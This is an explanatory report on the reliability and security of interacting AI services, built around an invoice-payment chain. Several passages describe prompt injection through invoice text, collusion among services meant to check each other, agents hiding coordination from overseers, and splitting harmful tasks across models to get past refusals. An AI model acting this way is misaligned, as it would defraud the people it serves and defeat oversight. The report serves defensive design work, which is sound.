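# Reliability, security and interoperability of interacting AI services: what can be assured and what remains open

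## What interacting AI services are and why reliable parts do not guarantee a reliable system

An AI service is a system, built on an AI model, that people or other software can call to do a task, such as translating a contract or reading an invoice. AI services increasingly call one another. A composed system is two or more AI services working on one job, together with any ordinary software between them. Some of these services may be agents, which choose their own steps and act through tools such as a web browser, a database or a payment system. Often one service, the orchestrator, splits the job, hands out the parts and combines the results.

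For example, a company's accounts department receives an invoice for 4,800 euros from a supplier. The company's orchestrator sends the invoice to a document-reading service, which returns the supplier's name, the amount and a bank account number. The orchestrator then sends the name to a supplier-checking service, which looks it up in company registers, and asks a payment agent at the company's bank to pay. A different provider runs each of the three services, and the company cannot look inside any of them.

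Every handover here crosses a trust boundary, a point where data or authority passes between parties that do not control each other. The document reader receives only data, while the payment agent also receives authority, because the orchestrator's message permits it to move the buyer's money.

The buyer wants the supplier to get 4,800 euros, once, by the due date. Reliability is the degree to which the system does this under stated conditions. Security is the degree to which it withstands deliberate attack. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka et al., 2025) uses the customary division of security into confidentiality (only authorised parties can see the information), integrity (nobody can alter it undetected) and availability (legitimate users can reach it when they need it). Interoperability means that services from different makers can exchange messages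 and interpret them the same way. Much of continental Europe writes 4,800 as 4.800. If an invoice-reading service copies that figure faithfully and a payment agent reads the point as a decimal, the agent will pay 4.80 euros, even though the message arrived intact and in a valid format. Open standards such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP), for connecting AI applications to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), for handing tasks between agents, specify much of the form of such messages but less of their meaning.

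*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, defines a composed system as one with separately addressable participants, where the output of one can affect another. Counting models is a poor way to identify such a system. Under this definition, the document reader and the supplier checker are two participants even if both run on the same developer's model, while a planner and a critic working inside a single service are one.

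### Chain, hub and peer network

The same four parties can pass the invoice around in different ways.

| Arrangement | Path of the invoice | Who picks the next step | Who can see the whole job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | buyer → reader → checker → bank | each service, for the one after it | nobody, unless the services forward their records |
| Hub | buyer ⇄ reader; buyer ⇄ checker; buyer ⇄ bank | the buyer's orchestrator | the buyer, as far as the messages go |
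| Peer network | any service ⇄ any other | whichever service holds the task | nobody, and the participants may change on the way |

In the chain, the bank's agent can move the money but is furthest from the page the payment is based on. It receives what the checker passed on, which may not include what the reader saw. In the hub, the orchestrator can compare the reader's amount with the original purchase order before any money moves, but a fault in the orchestrator reaches every service, and so does an attacker who has taken it over. In a peer network, the checker can ask the reader to look again without involving the buyer, who may then never learn which services took part.

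Yang and colleagues treat layout, the placement of authority (credentials, budgets, tool permissions) and the reach of oversight as separate dimensions. They warn that a change of architecture often shifts several of these at once, so a comparison between two designs seldom isolates the effect of layout. In all three arrangements, each provider keeps control of its own model, standing instructions, updates and logs.

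### How these systems differ from ordinary web services

Companies have linked their web services to those of other organisations for decades. A conventional credit check service accepts a fixed set of fields and returns another fixed set, and the same request on the same data gives the same answer. An AI service may not keep to fixed inputs and outputs, and it may answer the same request differently even when the data has not changed.

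Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva, in a 2025 essay for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, point out that current agents can give different outputs for the same input. A document reader that read a page correctly in a trial may therefore misread it a week later. Retrying, a standard fix for a failed web request, may return a second answer that disagrees with the first, so the orchestrator needs a rule for choosing between them.

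Much of what passes between the services is also ordinary prose. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues regard free-form communication as essential for AI systems to take on varied tasks, so removing it would take away part of what made the services attractive. Software can reject a date in the amount field, but that kind of check can't catch a message that says "the supplier appears to be in good standing" when the checker established only that the supplier's name is in a register.

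Facts also get lost when services pass prose to one another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions on each of 100 news articles. GPT-3.5 then rewrote each article repeatedly in different styles, such as for teenagers or in a humorous tone, and answered the questions after each rewrite. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. This shows how quickly detail can be lost when each step sees only the wording of the previous one. However, these are old models, asking for humour invites some loss, and the model was never sent back to the original text. The figures also don't estimate the loss for an invoice, whose amount can be sent in a fixed field.

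A language model also differs in how it takes its input. It receives the instruction "extract the amount" and the invoice itself as one stream of text, so a sentence in the invoice telling the reader to use a new account may act as a command. In prompt injection, an attacker plants such text on purpose. Chains of services increase the risk because, as Hammond and colleagues observe, delegation transmits goals and instructions as well as information. Unlike a distorted number, a distorted sentence can change what the next service tries to do and not only its result.

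Finally, a provider can replace the model behind a service while the address, fields and price stay the same. The buyer's earlier tests were then run on a different system from the one now in use. Hammond and colleagues expect many agents to be built on a small number of similar models. If so, one developer's update, or one flaw, could affect both the document reader and the supplier checker on the same day, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

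### Four roles of interaction in a failure

A failure in a composed system can have causes unrelated to the composition. Yang and colleagues propose testing for this by removing the connection in question and seeing whether the failure persists, changes in size or disappears. They designed their four labels for security failures, but ordinary faults can be classified in much the same way.

Suppose the document reader misreads 4,800 euros on a smudged invoice as 4,300. A clerk who used the reader alone and typed its result into a banking form would also have paid the wrong amount. The system inherits this failure from the reader, and the remedy is a better reader. An experimenter who observes such an error among several agents learns nothing from it about how they interact.

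Now the reader gets the account number wrong, and the orchestrator stores it in a supplier record that all later jobs consult. The next six invoices go to the same wrong account. Interaction has amplified a fault that would otherwise have been one bad line on one screen, where somebody might still have noticed it. Interaction can also amplify a fault by making it more likely, extending its reach or giving it greater privilege, as when a harmless misreading reaches a service that can spend money.

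In other cases, no single service is at fault. The supplier checker confirms that the supplier exists, and the payment agent confirms that the order came from the buyer. Both work as their providers promised, but neither checks that the account number belongs to the supplier, because each provider assumed the other's service did so. An invoice with a real supplier's name and a fraudster's account number is therefore paid. Testing the services one at a time will not find this failure, because it comes from how they are combined. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on human judgement in autonomous systems, points out that accidents can come from interactions among controllers even when every component works as designed, and concludes that checks on components cannot replace checks on the system.

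The remaining role concerns properties that exist only between parties. Suppose the buyer requires two independent approvals for any payment above 1,000 euros, and the reader and the checker supply them. If one attacker controls both, the system can still collect two approvals, but they no longer protect the buyer. Independence is a relation between services, so no service can have it alone. The removal test doesn't work here because cutting the relation also removes the property under study. A fair comparison keeps both approvals and replaces one approver with a service outside the attacker's control.

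A buyer who classifies a failure correctly knows whether to seek a better service, limit a connection, add a missing check or reconsider the choice of parties. This is harder when the failure spans companies, because the buyer can disconnect its own orchestrator but cannot rerun the bank's agent on last month's model. Yang and colleagues audited 44 evaluation and benchmark works and list isolating interaction effects among the open problems. The Cooperative AI Foundation's call for research proposals, *Multi-Agent Security*, seeks work on which vulnerabilities multi-agent systems have that single agents lack. In 2025 the SIPRI essay found no framework that required, or even enabled, AI laboratories to evaluate their agents together.

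### From bounded services to "non-compositional" security

The idea of advanced AI as a collection of services is older than today's agents. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed a model called Comprehensive AI Services as an alternative to the then common picture of a future AI as one powerful agent with its own goals. He defined a service as a task performed for a client, which could be a program. High-level services would employ and coordinate narrower ones, much as modern software does, and each would serve those above it and be a client of those below.

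On this account, joining focused components would produce broad ability and also improve safety, because tasks are bounded and some services could compete with others or criticise their proposals. Drexler also argued that a system of rational agents need not itself behave like a single agent pursuing one aim. He warned briefly that coupled services might develop unintended agent-like behaviour, and said that the conditions for avoiding it needed further study.

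Hammond and colleagues' report sorts failures by the agents' incentives. Agents with the same goal may fail to cooperate (miscoordination), agents with different goals may clash (conflict), and agents that ought to compete may cooperate (collusion). The report also names seven risk factors, including private information, network effects and feedback between systems that adapt to one another. It argues that errors acceptable in isolation can compound, and that a system can work as intended locally while contributing to serious harm globally.

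The two reports differ most on services that check one another. Drexler held that designers could readily prevent collusion among such systems. Hammond and colleagues reply that very few people have investigated whether this kind of oversight survives collusion. The dependence on a few underlying models also weakens Drexler's case, since he expected different services to be substantially distinct systems. A service that checks another's proposals adds little if it misses the same errors. Drexler's worry that agent-like behaviour could arise from a collection of services remains largely conjecture. Hammond and colleagues call their discussion of it "necessarily quite speculative", and it is the only risk factor for which they offer no case study.

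Schroeder de Witt and colleagues make the strongest claim, in an agenda first published in 2025 and revised in April 2026. They argue that security in multi-agent systems is "non-compositional", meaning that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. They add that an overseer who reads every message may still miss the danger, because agents can hide coordination inside text that looks innocent. The agenda openly anticipates threats that the structure of these systems permits but that few people have yet observed, and it does not estimate how often they occur.

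There are now proofs that reliable parts do not guarantee a reliable system. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) models what agents can do as a set of capabilities, some of which arise only from two others together. Suppose the supplier checker may change the bank account on a supplier's record, and the payment agent may pay whatever account the record shows. Together they can send the buyer's money to an account of their choosing, which neither can do alone. The proof needs only three capabilities, one of which requires both of the others. The problem could not arise if every capability followed from a single other one, because anything two agents could reach together would already be within reach of one of them alone. Accountants have long guarded against the same problem by not letting one clerk hold both powers.

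*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches the same result from a different definition. It defines an agent as safe in isolation if, running alone, the agent never requests a program from a dangerous set, whatever its input. It then constructs pairs of safe agents that together do request one. Both proofs show that a system is not guaranteed to be safe just because each part passed, but they do not establish how often real systems fail in this way.

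Jones and colleagues (2024), whose work Hammond and colleagues describe, split malicious tasks between a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker model that does not. The combination succeeded at generating vulnerable code 43% of the time, compared with less than 3% for single models. In that experiment, a person deliberately combined the models. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) compared multi-agent designs with standalone agents in three environments and found the multi-agent versions more vulnerable in most configurations. Teams of specialists did better on ordinary tasks but were up to 3.8 times more vulnerable. No design was safer everywhere, but a buyer cannot judge an architecture's security from its accuracy.

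The largest collection of failures without an attacker is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which sorts 1,642 execution records from seven software frameworks into 14 kinds of failure. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) cites one breakdown in which about 42% of failures came from poor specification and system design, about 37% from misalignment between agents, and the rest from faulty checking and stopping. *ToMAS* (2026) slightly overstates the case when it reads the taxonomy as evidence that coordination, more than the underlying models, is the weak point. An ambiguous role description would cause problems for a single agent too, so by the removal test part of the 42% may be inherited, and only the 37% clearly comes from interaction.

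*ToMAS* also reports that at equal cost the simpler set-up generally beats a team of agents. A buyer who wants several services only to get better answers should try one service first. The buyer has less choice when paying the invoice, because only the bank can move money out of the buyer's account.

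## Stating what each service promises and calculating what the chain can promise

A buyer who relies on other companies to read, check and pay an invoice cannot inspect their models, but can ask each provider to put its promise in writing. A service contract states what a service guarantees and which assumptions about its inputs and surroundings must hold for the guarantee to apply. Programmers have long written such contracts for ordinary software components. A contract for an AI service must also state a probability, because no provider can guarantee that a language model will read every page correctly, and a model version, because the probability applies only to that version.

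A contract for the document reader might look like this:

| Term | Content |
|---|---|
| Assumptions | Printed invoice in English or German, at most five pages, one supplier, one total |
| Guarantee | Total in euro cents as a whole number, supplier's name, account number, all as printed |
| Probability | All three fields right on at least 97% of invoices that meet the assumptions |
| Judging | A clerk's reading of a random sample; a refusal to read counts as a miss |
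| Model version | One named version; the 97% lapses if the provider changes the model |
| Time limit | 60 seconds; a later answer counts as a miss |

Asking for amounts in whole cents removes the confusion between 4,800 and 4.800. Deciding how to count refusals is harder. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for specifying company agents, makes the judging procedure part of the contract and defines success as a class of acceptable outcomes, which can include a justified refusal or a handover to a person. That suits agents, which can reach a good result by several routes. But if refusals always counted as success, a reader that refused every invoice would have a perfect record. A refusal still does far less harm than a wrong account number, so a careful buyer asks for the refusal rate and the error rate separately.

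*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) separates hard constraints, where one violation is a breach, from soft ones, which an agent may break if it recovers within a set number of steps. A hard constraint on the payment agent might be never to pay an account missing from the supplier record, and a soft one might be to log a reason for each payment. The paper's definition sets a minimum probability that the agent breaks no hard constraint during a whole session, which is a much stronger promise than the same probability for each step. If an agent has a 99.9% chance of keeping a rule at each step, independently of the other steps, it has only about a 95% chance of finishing a fifty-step job without a violation.

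Agents can overuse resources other than time, such as tokens, the units of text by which providers usually charge. *Agent Contracts* (2026) adds limits on such resources and reports that these limits cut token use by 90%.

### Matching each guarantee to the next assumption

In assume-guarantee reasoning, an engineer checks that each service's guarantee satisfies the next service's assumptions. If it does at every handover, and the first service's assumptions hold, the last service's guarantee follows. In the invoice chain, this check exposes the unverified bank account before any money moves, because an entry in the register does not satisfy the payment agent's assumption that the account belongs to the supplier. The buyer has to add a service or a phone call that establishes who owns the account.

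Separating assumptions from guarantees also helps settle who is at fault. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) describes a refund agent whose contract assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorisation and guarantees that the agent stays within the authorised limit. A supervising program follows the agent's tool calls and treats the contract as active until it can establish that an assumption has failed or that the agent has broken its guarantee. *Soteria* (2026) attaches conditions to each tool's inputs and results and adds rules about the order of calls. For example, an agent may cancel a reservation only after looking up that same reservation. The buyer could likewise require a check on an account number before any payment to it.

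A service can satisfy such a contract even when its output is wrong. Under the usual logical definition, which *ScenicProver* (2025) applies to systems with learned components, a run satisfies the contract if the guarantee holds or the assumption fails. If only 40% of the buyer's invoices meet the reader's assumptions, and the reader gets 95% of those right, the contract holds on 98% of invoices, but the buyer can count on a correct reading for only 38%. The buyer needs to know how often its own invoices meet the assumptions, and how often the reader is right when they do.

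This kind of reasoning works best with fixed fields and stable behaviour. Prose undermines it, because software can't prove that a loosely worded sentence meets the next service's assumption. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that rewording an input may not change its meaning, while two nearly identical inputs can mean quite different things. They propose guarantees that weaken in proportion to how far an input strays from the assumption, instead of failing entirely. That requires a way to measure distance between meanings, which they say does not yet exist for language models.

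In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) renamed fields and altered date formats in agents' tools, and most models handled these changes. When they reworded the instructions without changing the meaning, several models did markedly worse, especially on open-ended web tasks. Anything a later service depends on should therefore be passed in a typed field.

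Changes in the inputs cause a different problem, because they can leave the buyer unprotected even though the contract is still true. The invoice reader's 97% comes from a particular mix of invoices. If the buyer takes on suppliers who send photographs of handwritten bills, the contract's assumptions fail and the guarantee no longer applies. If the invoice reader's provider changes its model and the new one abbreviates company names, the supplier checker receives inputs on which nobody has measured its success.

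### What formal specification covers

Engineers can precisely specify properties that do not depend on what the messages mean. Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik (2025), in *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems*, specify 30 such properties in temporal logic, a notation for what must always or eventually happen. They model the states that each sub-task passes through and a host agent, an orchestrator that also talks to the user and delegates work through A2A and MCP.

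| Kind of property | Host agent | Sub-task | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liveness | 6 | 6 | Every user request eventually gets a response |
| Safety | 5 | 5 | The host calls an outside service only after that service has passed validation |
| Completeness | 1 | 0 | Every request leads to a clarification or a plan |
| Fairness | 2 | 0 | Every call to another agent eventually gets a response |
| Reachability | 2 | 0 | The host can always reach a state in which it replies |
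| Transition constraints | 0 | 3 | A failed sub-task with no fallback goes to a retry, an error or cancellation |

Allegrini and colleagues do not report verifying a running system. In their case study, they argue on paper that the properties would constrain an attacker at four points. They leave it to future work to derive models from real code so that software can look for violations. They also assume that the validation module is correct. This component decides whether an outside service is fit to use, and it is one of the hardest parts to build.

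The 30 properties don't cover two of the buyer's needs, timely responses and correct results. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so a response a year after the due date satisfies it. A reader that takes the right steps in the right order but returns 4,300 euros instead of 4,800 violates none of the properties. Specifications of this kind can expose deadlocks and skipped checks, but the success rates have to be measured.

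### The arithmetic of the invoice chain

Suppose the orchestrator passes on the right documents and fields in 99% of jobs, the reader is right in 97%, the supplier checker in 98% and the payment agent in 99.5%. The job succeeds only if all four do. If the failures are independent, so that a failure of one service makes a failure of another neither more nor less likely, the rates multiply:

0.99 × 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.995 = 0.936

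If the failures are not independent, the chain's success rate still lies between 93.5% and 97%. It is lowest when no two services fail on the same invoice, because the failure rates then add up to 1 + 3 + 2 + 0.5 = 6.5%. It is highest when the other services fail only on invoices that the reader has already got wrong, which leaves the chain with the reader's 3% failure rate.

For a short chain of good services, wrongly assuming independence can overstate success by at most 0.14 percentage points. The error can be much larger for longer or weaker chains. A chain of twenty services that each succeed 95% of the time would complete 36% of jobs if the services were independent, but could complete anywhere from none to 95% if they were not. Bhardwaj and colleagues show that the guaranteed minimum for a chain of four services is zero whenever their average success rate is below 75%.

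Bensalem and colleagues use the same lower bound, and also give a formula that raises it by adding the rates at which each pair of services fails together. That formula is wrong for three services. If all three fail on the same 10% of jobs, it gives a success rate of 100%, when the true rate is 90%. Adding the joint failure rates only for neighbouring services in the chain gives a valid lower bound.

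Measuring the rates on the wrong inputs causes a much larger error. The figures above hold only if each service's rate was measured on the inputs that the previous service actually sends. Suppose the checker's provider measured its 98% on company names typed by clerks, but the checker is right only 91% of the time on the names the reader returns, with their stray punctuation and missing legal forms. The chain then completes 87% of jobs instead of 93.6%.

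Bensalem and colleagues also give the exact calculation, which multiplies the first service's success rate by the second's rate on jobs where the first succeeded, then by the third's rate on jobs where the first two succeeded, and so on. It holds however the services depend on one another. In a hub, the buyer can collect these rates itself, but in a chain of separate companies it needs the providers' records. If validation points between services catch and correct errors, the plain product understates what the chain achieves.

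When nobody can measure all these rates, Bhardwaj and colleagues propose that the buyer record which services fail together on the same jobs. A program then finds the lowest success rate consistent with those records and their sampling error. On data from a four-stage system, richer records raised this guaranteed minimum from 25% to 41%. Bhardwaj and colleagues also prove that fitting a standard statistical model of the dependence, a common shortcut, can become more misleading as data accumulate, because the estimate grows more precise around a wrong value. If the buyer can run whole jobs and check the outcomes, it is better to count how many succeed.

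### Three readers instead of one

The reader is the weakest service in the chain, so the buyer considers sending each invoice to three readers and accepting the answer that at least two of them give. Suppose each is wrong 3% of the time. If their errors are independent, at least two are wrong on

3 × 0.03² × 0.97 + 0.03³ = 0.26%

of invoices. A wrong majority is no more frequent than this, because two mistaken readers must also give the same wrong answer to outvote the third.

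Suppose half of each reader's errors have a common cause, such as an invoice template on which all three mistake the total before discount for the amount due. All three are then wrong together on 1.5% of invoices. The remaining errors, if independent, add less than 0.1 percentage points, so the majority is wrong on about 1.6% of invoices, six times the figure under independence. Using three readers instead of one therefore roughly halves the error rate, whereas with independent errors it would cut the rate by a factor of eleven.

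Shared failures do not lower a chain's overall reliability, because two services that fail on the same invoice spoil only one job. But they remove most of the benefit of having services catch one another's mistakes.

### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong answer. Among 71 models tested on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, against 33% for random choices among the wrong options. Among 349 models tested on 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, they matched 42% of the time, against 13% for random choices.

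Two models from the same developer, or with the same basic architecture, more often gave the same answer when both were wrong. So did more accurate models, even when the developer and architecture differed. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published link between them. In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and their errors, measured against human ratings, were also strongly correlated.

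The three-reader calculation requires knowing how often two models get the same question wrong, but the multiple-choice figures measure only how often two wrong answers match. Multiple choice also limits mistakes to a few tempting options, whereas a model can misread an invoice total in many ways.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often models err together. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, on 1,000 items that 100 people had labelled. If φ is the average correlation between the errors of two models, a panel of k models is worth

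k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. Kohli found a φ of 0.39, which makes nine models worth about 2.2 votes, and no number of further models with the same correlation would bring the total above 2.6. For the three invoice readers with half their errors in common, φ is about 0.49, and the formula makes them worth 1.5 independent readers.

The majority vote of the nine models was right on 72.0% of items, while the best single model was right on 71.8%. If the models' errors had been independent, the majority would have been expected to be right on about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong about 9% of the time. Kohli chose equal numbers of items on which people disagreed little, moderately and a lot, so many were harder to settle than the total on an invoice. But Kohli estimates that shared difficulty explains at most a third of the gap between the predicted and actual accuracy.

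Results from other fields agree. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not always select the right answer. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) found that five models together provided about as much information as 1.6 independent models.

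Bhardwaj and colleagues, who are independent researchers, deliberately varied the models. They studied 18,000 jobs that one agent handed to another. When both agents were copies of the same small Mistral model, both failed in 90% of the jobs where at least one failed. Part of that overlap may arise because the second agent works from what the first one sends. Replacing one copy with a different model reduced the overlap significantly. Choosing that model from another vendor did not reduce it significantly further, so requiring approvals from two vendors is weak protection.

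Redundancy still has some value. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which a majority vote over three AI-written versions of a program cut average failures from about 387 to 131. It also cites work by Nogueira and colleagues, who found that combining models gave less than half the gain that independence would predict, and that the gain depended heavily on which models they combined. A buyer should therefore choose readers by testing them on the same sample of its own invoices and counting how often they misread the same invoice. Using ordinary software to compare the total with the purchase order may help more than adding a third reader, because that software does not share a language model's weaknesses.

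### The same service, asked again

A buyer can't tell from a 97% success rate whether the reader fails on the same invoices every time. If it misreads a different 3% on each run, a second reading helps. If it always fails on one supplier's template, a second reading repeats the mistake, but the buyer can send that supplier's invoices to a clerk.

Researchers measure reliability over repeated runs with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all of them do. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) treats the first as an upper bound on success and the second as a lower bound on consistent performance. Pass@k is the wrong measure for a payment, because the buyer gets to make it only once. *GardenBench* (2026) cites a finding by Mehta (2025) that agents' success can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when all of eight runs must succeed.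 If every run had an independent 60% chance of success, only 1.7% of tasks would succeed eight times in a row, so those agents must have solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely.

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times on each of 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They removed deliberate randomness where the model's settings allowed. Their score for consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks, where p is the share of runs in which the agent solved the task. A task solved in all five runs scores 1, one solved in four scores 0.36 and one solved in three scores 0.04.

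Outcome consistency was low for all the models. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Across 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Five failures out of five get a consistency score of 1, just as five successes do, so a model that starts to solve some hard tasks some of the time becomes more useful but scores lower. This may partly explain why smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency.

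*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) ran two models, Luna and the stronger Sol, three times each on diagnosing the causes of faults. Luna solved 32–36% of cases in some runs but not all, compared with 7–8% for Sol. The share of cases solved at least once was only two to seven percentage points higher with Sol. The stronger model's main advantage on this task was therefore reliability, which counts against the view that capability and consistency advance separately. *ChiProgramBench* (2026) asked models to rebuild electronic circuits by experimenting on the circuits' pins. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed both of two runs on 5 of 18 tasks, or 7 when told more about the circuit's function. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did so on 6 tasks in either setting. The tasks are hard, so these low pass rates reflect limited ability as well as inconsistency.

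A contract should also state the length of the job, because success rates can fall as jobs get longer. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models over 23,392 runs and found that average success fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 52.1% on very long ones. Success hardly fell on structured data extraction, which resembles invoice reading. For an agent that plans its own steps, such as one that investigates a disputed invoice, the contract should state a separate success rate for long jobs.

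A buyer can also look for signs of error without knowing the right answers. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) collected 1,140 runs of six models on 19 tasks. When a model used the same tools in much the same order each time it did a task, it was right in 90.2% of runs, compared with 61.2% when the sequence varied. Differences in the details passed to the tools did not predict errors. The link between consistent tool sequences and accuracy is a correlation across tasks, and an agent can repeat the same wrong steps every time.

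### Holding a changing model to its contract

When a provider replaces the model, the wording of the contract can stay the same, but Bensalem and colleagues note that someone has to measure the rates again. A promise of 97% is therefore enforceable only for an identifiable version of the model. The provider would have to keep that version running for an agreed period, announce its successor in advance and let the buyer run both on the same invoices before switching. Spending limits and similar terms may change more often than the model. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* lets the parties put these terms in a separate document with its own version number, so they can change a spending limit without renegotiating the rest of the contract.

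The buyer also needs evidence of which version gave each answer. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes versioned, cryptographically signed rules for agents, and signed receipts for the decisions made under those rules. A receipt for each invoice could also name the model version. The signature would prove who issued the receipt and that nobody had altered it. But a provider could still sign a false version number, so the contract should give the buyer the right to inspect the provider's deployment records.

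Regular testing can reveal unannounced changes. A full run of *GardenBench* costs less than 50 dollars, so a buyer can afford to give the same model the same prompts every day and look for drift. An ordinary significance test is designed for one look at a sample of fixed size, so a buyer who applies it daily will eventually get false alarms from chance bad streaks. Bhardwaj and colleagues provide a test that remains valid whenever the buyer stops. Small declines still take time to establish, and a fall from 97% to 95% needs several hundred checked invoices.

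If the rate falls, the provider may reply that the buyer's invoices have changed. Both sides can prepare for this dispute by agreeing on a fixed set of reference invoices when they sign. A lower score on that set suggests that the model is the cause, while a lower score only on current invoices suggests that the inputs are. An independent party should keep part of the set secret, because a provider that knows all the reference invoices can tune its model to them. The contract then has to specify the consequence of a confirmed shortfall, such as a return to the earlier version, a refund or the right to leave.

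## Keeping one service's fault from spreading

A contract can state how often the document reader will fail, but it doesn't limit the damage a failure does later in the chain. Failure propagation is the spread of a fault from one service to others that depend on it. In the invoice chain, this can happen in four ways: a later service accepts a wrong answer that looks right, retries overload a struggling service, a supplier that several services share goes down, or a false record enters memory that later jobs consult. The operator, the person who runs the composed system and watches its dashboards, sees something different in each case. Retrying, the obvious fix for a missing answer, can make an overload much worse.

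### A wrong answer that looks right

Suppose the supplier attaches a reminder about an older bill, and the reader returns that bill's total, 5,200 euros, instead of 4,800. The figure has the right format and sits in the right field. The supplier exists, so the checker approves the payment, and the bank's agent makes it. Every service reports success. The operator first hears of the fault from the supplier, or from an accountant reconciling the books at the end of the month. By then the reader may have made the same mistake on many other invoices.

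*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar case in which agents worked in sequence to estimate a probability. The later agents did not check whether the earlier ones had found substantial evidence, and the pipeline produced a confident estimate.

Wrong answers do more harm when they are well formed. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, planted faults in six multi-agent systems. On programming tasks, code that ran but did the wrong thing lowered performance more than code with syntax errors did. In all six systems, a comment claiming that someone had already fixed the bug could lead the other agents to accept faulty code. Three of the systems did better when the researchers raised the share of faulty lines in a message from 40% to 60%, because the other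 agents noticed the errors and asked for corrections.

Validation before hand-over means that software checks each output before the next service receives it. The simplest check covers only the format. *MASLab* (2025) examined one multi-agent system running on a small Qwen model and found that format errors made up between about a fifth and 57% of its failures, depending on the benchmark. That system was an outlier, but a few lines of ordinary code can detect format errors like these. The 5,200 euros would pass a format check. To catch that error, the software must compare the amount with something the reader did not produce, such as the purchase order.

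The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) lists four kinds of hand-over fault, which earlier researchers named. In the invoice chain, a data gap could be a missing account number, referential drift could be the phrase "the supplier" coming to mean the wrong company in a group, signal corruption could be an altered amount, and a capability gap could be a request that the receiving service cannot carry out. Software can easily detect the missing number. It can prevent the mix-up between companies if the services pass register numbers instead of names, but it can detect the altered amount only if it has another copy to compare it with.

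*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that many systems have a verifier that makes only superficial checks. The paper's Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy draws its categories from a study of 150 execution records. Human annotators agreed closely (a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), and a language model then labelled the full collection. The current version attributes 44.2% of failures to system design, 32.3% to misalignment between agents and 23.5% to verification. The first two figures replace the 42% and 37% that other papers still quote. In one system, adding a check against the task's objective improved results by 15.6%.

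These shares may not hold for a system that spans several companies. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the agents in the recorded runs shared an orchestrator and a workspace. Agents with separate owners and private information also fail in ways the taxonomy doesn't cover, for example because one never discovers what another can do. Other failures get worse, such as when a task's scope changes as one agent delegates it to another. The bank's agent can't open the reader's workspace to see where the 5,200 came from, so the reader should send the figure's page and position with it.

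Validation also takes time and rejects some correct answers. Suppose the invoice reader is right on 970 of 1,000 invoices, and a validator rejects 80% of wrong readings and 2% of right ones. The validator stops 24 of the 30 wrong readings and lets six through. It also stops about 19 right ones, so a clerk has to examine about 43 invoices, almost half of which were read correctly.

An orchestrator that sends a rejected invoice back to the same reader may undo some of the benefit. If the reader cannot read a template, it may return a different wrong answer each time. The validator misses one wrong answer in five, so if its misses are independent, the chance that a wrong answer gets through rises from 20% with one attempt to 49% with three. A rejected invoice should therefore go to a different reader or to the clerk.

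### Retries that multiply

Suppose the supplier checker looks up companies through a data broker, which queries an official company register. The orchestrator, the checker and the broker each try a request up to three times. Then the register stops responding.

The broker calls the register three times and reports a failure to the checker. The checker tries the broker twice more, and each time the broker makes three more calls, which brings the total to nine. The checker then reports a failure to the orchestrator, which tries the checker twice more. One invoice therefore leads to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 calls to the register. A fourth layer with the same rule would raise the total to 81.

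The buyer's operator sees slow jobs and three calls to the checker per invoice, which looks harmless, while the register's operator sees a flood of traffic that resembles an attack. Neither can see that the calls multiply from one service to the next, because each company logs only its own calls.

The table compares this arrangement with one in which only the broker retries. It assumes that each call fails independently with the same probability.

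| Share of register calls that fail | Calls per invoice, three layers retry | Invoices served | Calls per invoice, one layer retries | Invoices served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | almost 100% | 1.01 | almost 100% |
| 50% | 2.0 | almost 100% | 1.75 | 87.5% |
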